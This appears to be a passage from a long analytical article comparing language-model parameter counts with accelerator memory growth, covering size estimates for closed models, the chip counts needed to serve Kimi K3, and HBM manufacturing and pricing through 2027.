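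After removing the flooring and the flagged questions, they estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. They warned readers not to take 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5, because they thought a six-fold drop after two reasonable corrections showed that the method could not yet determine the size of closed models.

Li largely agreed. In a comment under their post, he wrote that he had made the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days. He tried a dozen combinations of scoring rule and reference models. The resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he concluded that "no single point estimate is honest".

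In the revised paper Li no longer penalises wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and flooring makes no difference. He also dropped 89 ambiguous questions and now fits the line to 93 open-weight models. He gives each closed model a range with a stated 90% probability:

| Model | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
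| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The range for GPT-5.5 includes the original estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters and, barely, the replication's 1.5 trillion, so the revision doesn't establish which is right. Li chose the new scoring rule because it has nothing to adjust. That is a good reason, but other rules fit the open-weight models equally well. A quarter-point penalty fits them slightly better and puts GPT-5.5 at 3.0 or 4.1 trillion, depending on flooring.

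Scoring without a penalty for wrong answers also favours models that guess. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated to be smaller than several older Claude models, almost certainly because it more often declines to answer when it is unsure. Li treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower limits. Training after the main run can also raise a score substantially. The line puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size.

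The fitted line is least reliable for the largest models, which matter most here. The fit includes only two model sizes of about a trillion parameters or more: about 1 trillion for Kimi K2's successors and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When V4 Pro answers without reasoning first, it scores so badly that the method's estimate is about a tenth of its actual size.

The few outside checks provide mild support for these estimates. Li estimates that Grok 3 has 2.1 trillion parameters, compared with Musk's figure of 3 trillion. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, a third of the reported size, and GPT-4o's to about 390 billion, twice Erdil's estimate. These differences are all within the two methods' stated margins of error. But the methods disagree about how much OpenAI's models shrank. GPT-4o is about a ninth the size of GPT-4 by Erdil's estimate and nearly two thirds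 by the question scores.

Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed other parts of Li's work. Factual accuracy rises steadily with size, and in mixture-of-experts models it follows total parameters more closely than active ones. Newer models store no more obscure facts than older models of the same size, though they reason far better. This gives developers a lasting reason to build models with very many parameters, unless they are content to let the model look facts up, as Harrowell expects agents to do.

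### Erdil's two forecasts

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's next large model, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected that generation in the first half of 2025. Of the leading closed models of 2025, only Grok 3 and Grok 4 have disclosed sizes, and both have 3 trillion parameters, well above GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. Li's central estimates are above GPT-4's size for Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely above it for GPT-5, and below it for Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.85 trillion, though that last figure is a lower limit. The forecast looks more right than wrong, but Li's ranges are too wide to score it properly. It failed for open-weight models in 2025, since DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were both much smaller than GPT-4.

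He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than ten-fold over three years. That period runs until about the middle of 2028, and the forecast is on course so far. Ten times Grok 3 would be 30 trillion parameters, but xAI plans 6 trillion for Grok 5, and the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5 is about half of the ten-fold figure. Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given time to reason, would serve most customers better than far larger ones. The largest models with published or planned sizes since mid-2025, from Kimi K2 to Grok 5, are all in that range.

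xAI may even have repeated the shrinkage of 2023. The Next Web puts its Grok 4.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, half the size of Grok 4. Musk described the new model as faster and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported, and the company charges $6 per million output tokens, against $25 for Opus 4.8. By Erdil's reasoning, the low price and the high speed fit a smaller model.

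### Has growth been 5% a year since 2021?

In May 2026 Omdia reported that the largest models have grown by about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. The announcement does not name the models Omdia compared, but the growth rates help narrow them down. Growth of 5% a year from GPT-3 would give a model of about 230 billion parameters in 2026, far below DeepSeek V4 Pro. Starting from the Switch Transformer or Wu Dao 2.0 gives 2.1 or 2.2 trillion, which is plausible. The earlier 100-fold growth also fits, because the largest version of Google's T5 had 11 billion parameters in 2019 and the Switch Transformer, which Google based on T5, had about 145 times as many.

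The finding therefore almost certainly depends on starting from the sparse models of 2021, as researchers called these early mixtures of experts. Other starting points give very different rates of growth up to Kimi K3, which came out two months after Omdia's announcement:

| Starting model | Total parameters | Date | Average growth per year to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | May 2020 | 57% |
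| Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | January 2021 | 11% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (largest dense model of 2021) | 530 billion | October 2021 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | March 2023 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | July 2024 | 163% |

Omdia is right that the record for model size has grown slowly, and including K3 only raises the growth rate from 5% to about 11%. The sparse models of 2021 are a fair starting point for studying storage, because a parameter takes up the same memory regardless of the model's quality. But they are a poor guide to the size of the models people want to use. The Switch Transformer, for example, was a research model that sent each token to a single expert per layer, and it never became the basis of a popular product.

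For someone who wants to adapt a model, the size of the best one available for download matters more than the record size. In December 2024, the best open-weight model had at most 123 billion parameters, according to the ranking that Erdil cited. In July 2026, the best was K3, which is at least 23 times as large. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third among all models, behind two closed ones. Smaller models have grown too. Omdia notes that the "small" models in common use now have 7 to 14 billion parameters, up from around 100 million, though each still fits on one good GPU.

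### What disclosure would settle

Moonshot's model card lists K3's total parameters, active parameters and precision, which are all a reader needs to place it in these comparisons. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the same three figures for each model they release, the argument about the size of closed models would end. They could start with models they no longer sell. The sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o alone would show whether Erdil was right about the shrinkage, and researchers could use them to test Li's method on two closed models.

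Without AI companies' cooperation, Li could put his questions to K3 and extend the fitted line from 1.6 to 2.8 trillion parameters, and Omdia could name the models behind its 5%. Neither step would reveal the size of models that companies keep for internal use, including any large ones they distil into their products.

The missing model sizes make the trend less certain, but they have less effect on hardware planning, because a customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 through OpenAI's service never has to store it, and anyone who downloads a model can see exactly how large it is.

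## Whether models are still outgrowing accelerator memory

Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many parameters as GPT-1, while Nvidia's best GPUs of 2026 have nine times as much memory as those of 2018. Almost all of that gap opened before the middle of 2021. Since then, memory per chip has grown faster than the record for model size, although the best downloadable models have recently grown faster than either.

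### Memory per accelerator

Nvidia's flagship data-centre GPUs have developed as follows:

| Released | GPU | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB per second |
| 2018 | V100, larger version | 32 GB | 0.9 TB per second |
| 2020 | A100 | 40 GB, later 80 GB | 1.6, later 2.0 TB per second |
| 2022 | H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
| 2024 | H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
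| 2024 | B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB per second |
| 2025 | B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB per second |
| 2026 | Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB per second |

Smith (2018), in *NVIDIA Bumps All Tesla V100 Models to 32GB, Effective Immediately*, reported the V100's upgrade less than a year after its launch. Taking that version as the starting point:

annual growth = (288 ÷ 32)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 0.32

Memory per GPU has therefore grown by about 32% a year, doubling every two and a half years. The rate is 38% a year when measured from the original 16 GB.

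Accelerator memory has grown in steps. The H100 had no more memory than the larger version of the A100. Nvidia then raised the capacity to 141 GB in the H200, which CRN's *Nvidia’s H200 GPU To One-Up H100 With 141GB Of HBM3e* (2023) describes as otherwise identical to the H100. Nvidia later went from 192 to 288 GB by stacking twelve layers of memory chips instead of eight, according to heise online's *Nvidia*. With Rubin, it kept the same capacity but made the memory faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Rubin's bandwidth at 22 TB per second, 2.75 times that of the B300, but Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB per second.

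Other makers have reached similar capacities. AMD (2026) lists 288 GB for its MI355X, and Google's Ironwood TPU of 2025 has 192 GB, six times as much as the TPU v3 of 2018. Memory on gaming cards has grown more slowly. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti had 11 GB in 2018, and its RTX 5090 of 2025 has 32 GB.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory grew more slowly across accelerators in general, doubling about every four years up to 2023. Flagship chips can improve faster than the average chip on sale, which is presumably why *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates separate growth rates for each year's top performers and for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

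The advertised capacity also slightly overstates what software can use. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 GB of usable memory for each B300 GPU in a rack. Nvidia lists 2.1 TB for a server with eight B300s, or about 262 GB each. These small differences can determine whether a model as large as K3 fits.

### Where the 410-fold rate came from

According to Gholami and colleagues, between 2018 and 2022 large Transformer models (the design behind nearly all language models) grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled every two years. They calculated both rates by fitting straight lines to the data on a logarithmic chart (linear regression). They excluded recommendation models, which pick products or videos for a user. These models had also grown very large, but most of their parameters are in lookup tables, and each request reads only a few rows.

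To show chips and models on one chart, Gholami and colleagues divided each GPU's memory by six bytes per parameter, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of model the GPU could train. An 80 GB GPU, for example, could train a model with about 13 billion parameters. The choice of six doesn't affect the growth rate, because dividing every chip's memory by the same number lowers the whole line without changing its slope. It does affect how far chips appear to be behind models, and six bytes is optimistic for full fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues put the memory needed for 65 billion parameters at more than 780 GB, or more than 12 bytes per parameter.

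The two-fold rate for memory agrees well with Nvidia's specifications. The 410-fold rate is much more sensitive to the choice of models. Model size grew about 160-fold every two years from GPT-1 to the dense Megatron-Turing NLG, but about 600-fold every two years from GPT-1 to the sparse Wu Dao 2.0.

Neither pace lasted. If models had kept growing 410-fold every two years after GPT-3, the largest would have had about 12 million trillion parameters by the middle of 2026. Gholami and colleagues wrote that even the largest cloud companies could not sustain that rate for long. Model size grew an average of 12-fold every two years from GPT-1 to K3, but only 2.5-fold every two years from GPT-3 to K3. Accelerator memory has grown 1.9-fold every two years since the 40 GB A100.

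### How many chips the largest models need

The number of chips needed just to store a model is easier to interpret than a pair of growth rates:

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

The next table applies this to well-known large models and leading GPUs of their time. It counts each GPU's full advertised memory, with none set aside for processing text.

| Model | Date | GPU | Chips at 16 bits | Chips at 4 bits |
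|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | V100, 32 GB | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | A100, 40 GB | 9 | 3 |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | A100, 80 GB | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-4 (reported size) | March 2023 | H100, 80 GB | 45 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100, 80 GB | 11 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | B200, 192 GB | 32 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | B300, 288 GB | 20 | 5 (6 as released) |

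Whether models are still outgrowing chips depends on which model the comparison starts with. Models seem to have outgrown chips since GPT-1 or GPT-3, but chips seem to be catching up if the comparison starts with the Switch Transformer or GPT-4, because the number needed has since fallen by half or more. Even a few months can matter, as when Nvidia doubled the A100's memory later in 2020 and cut the number of chips needed for GPT-3 from nine to five.

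Precision makes a larger difference. K3 is far larger than GPT-3, but its released form fits on six chips, while GPT-3 needed nine. AMD examined all 497,220 blocks of numbers in the download and found that K3's experts, stored at 4 bits with their scaling factors, take up 1,446 GB. The remaining 114 GB or so is mostly at 16 bits. The released model therefore needs six chips, although 2.8 trillion parameters at exactly 4 bits would fit on five. The 16-bit figures still matter for training every parameter, since training usually requires higher precision than running a model.

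The answer also depends on which models are compared. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are slightly larger than K3 and would need 21 B300s at 16 bits. Li's size range for GPT-5.5 corresponds to between 11 and 105. Among open-weight models, the number of chips needed has instead risen, from 11 for Llama 3.1 405B to 20 for K3.

Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) argue in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that developers soon fill any extra memory with more parameters, longer texts and larger caches, and that they drop memory-saving techniques such as quantisation until space runs short again. The record model size fits this argument poorly, because it grew less than two-fold between early 2021 and 2026, while memory per chip grew 3.6-fold. Moonshot also used quantisation rather than dropping it, training K3 for 4-bit parameters from the first fine-tuning stage even though chips had more memory than ever. The argument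 fits text length better, since K3 accepts a million tokens and GPT-3 accepted about 2,000.

### Why running K3 takes more chips than storing it

| GPU | Chips to store K3 as released | Chips in a working set-up |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| B200, 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300, 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X, 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The figures for Nvidia's B200 and B300 come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, which are not on vLLM's list of supported hardware.

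Part of the difference arises because servers usually contain eight GPUs. Eight B200s have a nominal total of 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little for K3, so the operator needs a second server.

Dividing the model also wastes some memory. AMD's software cuts most of K3's matrices into eight slices, one per GPU (tensor parallelism). But it copies some smaller parts to every GPU, so each one holds 205 GB of parameters rather than an exact eighth, 195 GB.

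The rest of the memory has to hold the users' text. AMD calculates that after loading K3 and one request of a million tokens, each MI355X would have more than a quarter of its memory free, which it considers substantial. vLLM says that K3 can "barely fit" on eight B300s, each with the same advertised memory as an MI355X. Both can be right if AMD and vLLM have different uses in mind. With the cache stored at 8 bits, each further request of a million tokens would add about 14.5 GB to every GPU, so roughly six more would fill the space that AMD counts as free. That is plenty for a small research group but very little for a public service. AMD's own trial used texts of at most 16,000 tokens and checked that the model gave correct answers, not how many people it could serve.

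### Pooling memory across a rack

Nvidia lists 13.4 TB of GPU memory for its GB200 rack, which has 72 GPUs with 186 GB of usable memory each, out of 192 GB. Even at 16 bits per parameter, K3 would fill less than half of the rack. The GB200 rack's successor, the GB300 rack, has about 20 TB, which Nvidia says is 30 times the memory of a server with eight H100s. A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB.

In 2018, a typical large server had eight V100s with 32 GB each. A Rubin rack has nine times as many GPUs, each with nine times as much memory, so the pool has grown 81-fold. Comparing the same three models with a gaming card, a data-centre GPU and a group of GPUs on fast links gives three different trends:

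| Model | Gaming cards | Data-centre GPUs | Fast-linked systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 at 16 bits, 2020 | 32 (11 GB each) | 9 | 1.1 servers of eight A100s |
| GPT-4 at 16 bits, 2023 | 150 (24 GB each) | 45 | 5.6 servers of eight H100s |
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits, 2026 | 175 (32 GB each) | 20 | 0.27 of a Rubin rack |
| Kimi K3 as released, 2026 | 49 (32 GB each) | 6 | 0.08 of a Rubin rack |

A rack of accelerators now has far more memory than the largest known models require, but a gaming card falls further short of the largest models than it did in 2020, even with the models quantized to 4 bits.

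A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack reaches its own memory much faster than another GPU's, although Nvidia describes the rack as acting like "a single, massive GPU". It reads its own memory at 8 TB per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, it can send data to any other GPU in the rack at 0.9 TB per second, which is about nine times slower. Its 400-gigabit network card connects it to GPUs outside the rack at 0.05 TB per second, which is 18 times slower again.

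These links have improved quickly. Counting both directions, an A100 could exchange 600 GB per second with other GPUs (Nvidia, 2020), and a Rubin GPU can exchange 3 TB per second. That five-fold increase in six years is well above the long-run trend of 1.4-fold every two years that Gholami and colleagues measured for links between chips.

A smaller pool of older GPUs can be rented by the hour. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Buying a rack is a much larger commitment, because it comes with all 72 GPUs, the switches that join them and liquid cooling. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out at 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, including cooling and other equipment. A university that could afford a rack might not have a room with enough power to run it.

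Running K3 takes skill because its design is so unconventional. LMSYS found that most of the assumptions in a typical program for running models "break somewhere". For example, most of K3's layers keep a running summary of the text, and software can reuse earlier work only if it copies that summary before the next token overwrites it. The vLLM developers also wrote their own routines for exchanging data between GPUs, which are 1.7 to 4.5 times as fast as Nvidia's standard ones.

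Few organisations could do this work themselves, but they can use the software that both groups have published. Anyone with eight B300s can start K3 with one command from vLLM's guide, and Hyperstack had its H100 version answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. The shortage of skill that Gholami and colleagues describe is therefore less of an obstacle to running models than it was, at least for popular models on standard hardware. Training is harder to package, although LMSYS also released software for training K3 by reinforcement learning the day the model's parameters came out.

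### Why Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators

Much of the efficiency that Moonshot AI expects from a large group of accelerators comes from expert parallelism, a different way of dividing the model. Each GPU holds whole experts, and the software sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. With 64 GPUs, each would hold 14 of each layer's 896 experts.

AMD's inventory of K3's parts allows a rough comparison for 64 B300s, with about 262 GB of usable memory each:

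- **Eight separate servers.** Each GPU holds 205 GB of parameters, which leaves 57 GB for the cache. All eight GPUs in a server hold the same cache, so the eight servers can store about 460 GB of different users' text.
- **One group of 64.** Each GPU holds its share of the experts (23 GB) and a full copy of everything else (114 GB), which leaves about 125 GB. Each GPU can hold the cache of different users, so the group can store about 8,000 GB.

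The same number of GPUs can thus keep roughly 17 times as much text in memory, before allowing for working space.

Serving more users at once also means each expert processes more tokens each time the GPU reads its weights. If K3 processes only 256 tokens together, each expert receives fewer than five on average.

In this arrangement, every token has to travel to its experts and back in each of 92 layers, and the GPUs wait if the links are slow. According to vLLM, tensor parallelism gives each user fast replies but leaves little room for the cache, while large-scale expert parallelism serves many more users but can slow each reply when the network is the bottleneck. A rack with 72 GPUs is large enough to meet Moonshot's recommendation and keeps all the traffic on fast links. A laboratory with a dozen users gains little from such a rack and can run K3 on eight GPUs.

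### Which comparison matters to whom

A hospital that wants to run a 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 28 GB of memory for the weights. No gaming card had that much in 2020, but a single RTX 5090 does, with a little left for the patient records the model processes. Because the hospital only needs a model of this size, K3's record size doesn't affect its plans.

Few university laboratories replace their hardware with every generation, so what matters to them is whether new models fit on the machines they already own. A server bought in 2021 with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of accelerator memory. At the end of 2024, it could hold DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, in about 336 GB at 4 bits. By July 2026, the best open-weight model was K3, which needs about two and a half times the server's memory at 4 bits. In about 18 months, the server went from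 having room for a leading open-weight model to being too small for the best one, even though memory on the newest chips was catching up with the record model size during that period.

Some laboratories might settle for a slightly smaller model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip* describes a deskside computer with 748 GB of memory, 252 GB of it high-bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model takes about 500 GB at 4 bits, so it would fit, though about half of it would be in the slower memory.

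A company that offers K3 to thousands of customers should count racks, since its costs and the speed of its replies depend on how many GPUs share fast links. The same applies to a service like Tinker. The number of chips matters to customers only because it affects the price and whether any are available to rent.

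## Why accelerator memory is expensive and grows slowly

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity, and manufacturers ruin some of the chips when they stack them. These costs would exist in any market, but they explain only part of the price Nvidia and other chip makers will probably pay for HBM in 2027. The rest comes from a shortage that began in the second half of 2025 and has raised the price of ordinary DRAM even faster than that of HBM. By mid-2026, a gigabyte of server memory cost slightly more than a gigabyte of the newest HBM.

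### How manufacturers make HBM

Chip manufacturers make many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes the HBM that Micron makes for Nvidia's B300. Each stack has twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies, or 36 GB in total, on top of a base die that connects them to the processor.

SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, presented its production process at Hot Chips 2026, an annual conference on chip design. Together with the final packaging, the main steps in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) are:

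1. Etch thousands of tiny holes into each DRAM wafer and fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between the layers.
2. Grind the wafer down from the back until it is very thin.
3. Cut out the dies, stack them on a base die, and join them through microscopic metal bumps.
4. Test each stack, so that a faulty one does not take up space in an expensive package.
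5. Mount the stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a sheet of very fine wiring.

The interposer is necessary because each stack of HBM3E, the generation used in the B300, has more than a thousand wires to the processor. Patel and colleagues explain that an ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many in the space. According to Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, the dies are also prone to warp and bond badly because they are about 1/25 the thickness of conventional DRAM. Applied Materials sells equipment to deal with this.

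### What limits the memory on one accelerator

An accelerator's memory capacity is a product of three numbers:

capacity = capacity per die × dies per stack × stacks per accelerator

The B300 has 8 memory stacks, each with 12 chips of 24 gigabits, for a total of 2,304 gigabits, or 288 GB. The number of stacks, the number of chips per stack and the capacity of each chip are all hard to increase.

An HBM die holds relatively little data for its size because so much of its area goes to moving data quickly. One HBM3E die can deliver 256 GB per second, compared with about 8 GB per second for a die of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary main memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). The data paths, power lines and vertical connections needed for this speed take up room. Patel and colleagues compare two older SK Hynix products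 and find that the DDR4 stores 85% more data per square millimetre than the HBM3.

The height of a stack limits how many dies it can hold. The top of the stack has to be level with the processor beside it. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, has already raised the height limit for HBM from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Going higher would require thicker processor wafers, which existing equipment cannot handle. To fit sixteen dies under the limit, SK Hynix had to roughly halve both the thickness of the dies and the gaps between them. In August 2026 it was producing HBM4, the next generation, with twelve dies and was still qualifying a sixteen-die version.

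Manufacturers could save more height with hybrid bonding, which joins the copper of neighbouring dies directly, without bumps. SK Hynix sees it as the way to stack twenty or more dies. Patel and colleagues are more sceptical, because memory makers have postponed it from one generation to the next. Heat also gets worse as stacks grow, and DRAM tolerates it badly. SK Hynix expects heat to become the main limit at around twenty dies.

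Taller stacks also fail more often. Patel and colleagues use a simple formula for the share of stacks that survive assembly:

working stacks = (success rate per bond)^(number of bonds)

If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of eight-die stacks will work, 89% of twelve-die stacks and 85% of sixteen-die stacks. Real yields fall faster, because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many. Patel and colleagues think manufacturers lose even more when making the dies. Yields improve with practice. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Targets HBM4 Price Parity with SK hynix* (2025) put the yield of Samsung's DRAM for HBM4 at around 50%. By August 2026, the reported yield of Samsung's HBM4 was around 80%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing in the* (2026), though the two figures may not cover the same stage of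 production.

Finally, space limits the number of stacks. They have to sit right against the processor, and designers usually reserve two of its four edges for other connections. Micron calculates that the dies in eight twelve-die HBM4 stacks already have more than eight times the area of the GPU, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). More stacks would need a larger interposer, and packaging capacity is also scarce. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) reports that customers have booked all the packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work, until at least the middle of 2027.

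### The wafer penalty

At the same conference, Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron said that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity. He said the gap is "definitely not getting better" with newer generations. Each generation has faster connections, more banks (blocks of memory cells that work in parallel) and larger dies than the last. Micron could narrow the gap by accepting lower performance, but Sreeramaneni said it would not.

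Micron sells HBM and benefits if customers think its high price is unavoidable. A rough check is possible with estimates from the market research firm TrendForce, which covers all three large manufacturers in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Dividing HBM's share of wafers by its share of the data capacity that those wafers yield, and then doing the same for all other DRAM, gives the ratio between them:

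| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM capacity produced | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Wafer area per gigabyte, compared with other DRAM | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |

These figures support a penalty of about three. They are weaker evidence that the penalty is growing, because rounding in the published shares could explain much of the change.

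At three times the wafer area of DDR5 per gigabyte, the HBM needed to store Kimi K3's 1.56 TB uses as much wafer area as 4.7 TB of DDR5, or about 73 server modules of 64 GB each. Each wafer that a manufacturer switches from DDR5 to HBM therefore reduces the total supply of memory.

### Memory's share of what an AI chip costs

Epoch AI has estimated memory's share of spending on AI-chip components. It broke down the cost of making each chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon into HBM, processor dies, advanced packaging and everything else, then multiplied those costs by the number of chips produced each quarter.

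| | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory's share, central estimate | 52% | 63% |
| Range if only the cost of memory is uncertain | 48 to 56% | 60 to 67% |
| Range if every cost is off in the least favourable direction | 42 to 62% | 54 to 73% |

The share probably increased, although the widest ranges overlap. For it to have stayed flat, Epoch AI must have made large errors in opposite directions in the two quarters, which seems unlikely because it used the same method for both. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* also puts HBM at about half the manufacturing cost of the H100 and more than 60% for the Blackwell generation that followed.

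Chip makers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. Much of the added HBM spending went to buying more memory, because newer accelerators carry more of it and companies bought more accelerators. The estimates end before the price increases of 2026 and 2027. If memory prices rose 2.2-fold and all other costs stayed at their late-2025 level, an average AI chip would cost about 75% more to make, and memory would make up nearly four fifths of the total cost.

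### Three suppliers and one supply of wafers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They also make nearly all HBM. According to figures Hart cites, SK Hynix earned half of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung a third and Micron most of the rest.

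Suppliers sell HBM and ordinary DRAM on different terms. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM change every quarter, whereas HBM prices are negotiated a year at a time. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supplies in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and early prices for HBM3E were well below those of 2025. Within months, cloud companies were buying so much DDR5 for their servers that it ran short. Suppliers renegotiated some HBM contracts, but HBM prices still lagged behind.

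If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of DDR5, it has to sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce estimates that server DDR5 overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026. In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4 and giving more capacity to ordinary DRAM. A supplier that can do this is in a stronger position to negotiate its next HBM contracts. Nvidia and its rivals now have to outbid buyers of ordinary server memory as well as one another.

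Long-term contracts leave little memory for other buyers. Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that these contracts tie up a growing share of the world's DRAM capacity. Micron has sold all its HBM for 2026 and has agreements covering most of its 2027 output at much higher prices.

### Why sources disagree about HBM and DDR5 prices

SemiAnalysis has put the price of HBM at three or more times that of DDR5 per gigabyte. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and it expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. But Tom's Hardware put the ratio at about five in August 2026. These ratios use prices from different dates and different kinds of sale.

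Large buyers negotiate contract prices with manufacturers. Spot prices apply to immediate purchases and tend to move first. They began to soar in May 2025, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Retail prices are what shops charge for finished modules. HBM is sold almost entirely at contract prices because a few chip makers buy nearly all of it.

Samsung's revenue from ordinary DRAM averaged $0.36 per gigabit in 2025, and SK Hynix's averaged $0.40 (S&P Global, 2026). *General-Purpose DRAM Surpasses HBM Margin Rates* (Kim, 2026) reports that a 64 GB server module cost $1,200 to $1,300 by the end of May 2026. The table converts these and other prices to dollars per gigabyte.

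| Date | Product | Kind of price | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ordinary DRAM, Samsung and SK Hynix | Average revenue | about $3 |
| August 2025 | 32 GB DDR5 kit for desktop computers | Retail | $3.40 to $4.40 |
| Late 2025 | SK Hynix HBM3E, twelve dies | Contract, reported | about $10 |
| May 2026 | 64 GB DDR5 server module | Industry estimate | $19 to $20 |
| August 2026 | 32 GB DDR5 kit for desktop computers | Retail | about $12 |
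| 2026 | HBM4, twelve dies | Contract, reported | about $17 |

In 2025 HBM cost roughly three times as much as ordinary DRAM, as SemiAnalysis says. TrendForce's figure of four to five times uses the price of server DDR5 before it rose sharply, and probably the price of HBM3E before buyers negotiated it down. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM then rose by at least 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and by about 60% more in the second. By the middle of the year a gigabyte of HBM4 cost less than a gigabyte in a server module, so the gap had closed sooner and further than TrendForce had forecast. Tom's Hardware's figure of five times appears to be out of date. HBM4 is only 1.4 times as expensive per gigabyte as even the desktop kit, the cheapest DDR5 in the table for 2026.

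One figure still doesn't fit. Kim puts the same server module at around $500 a year earlier, but TrendForce's price increases imply about $250.

### What the 2027 price rise would mean

Hart, citing the *Korea Economic Daily*, reports that a 36 GB stack of HBM4 could go from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. An accelerator with 288 GB needs eight stacks:

2026: 8 × $600 = $4,800

2027: 8 × $1,300 = $10,400

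박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, shows that TrendForce's 121% is the rise in the average price of all HBM, not in HBM4 contract prices as Hart describes it. The average rises partly because buyers are moving from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4, so it overstates the increase for any one product. By November, TrendForce forecast an average of $3.70 per gigabit, up from $1.67, with HBM4 between $3 and $5.50, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*.

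Goldman Sachs expected a much smaller rise. In August, Money Today (2026) reported its forecast of $17 per gigabyte for 2027, up 44%.

| Forecast for 2027 | Price per gigabyte | Memory for a 288 GB accelerator |
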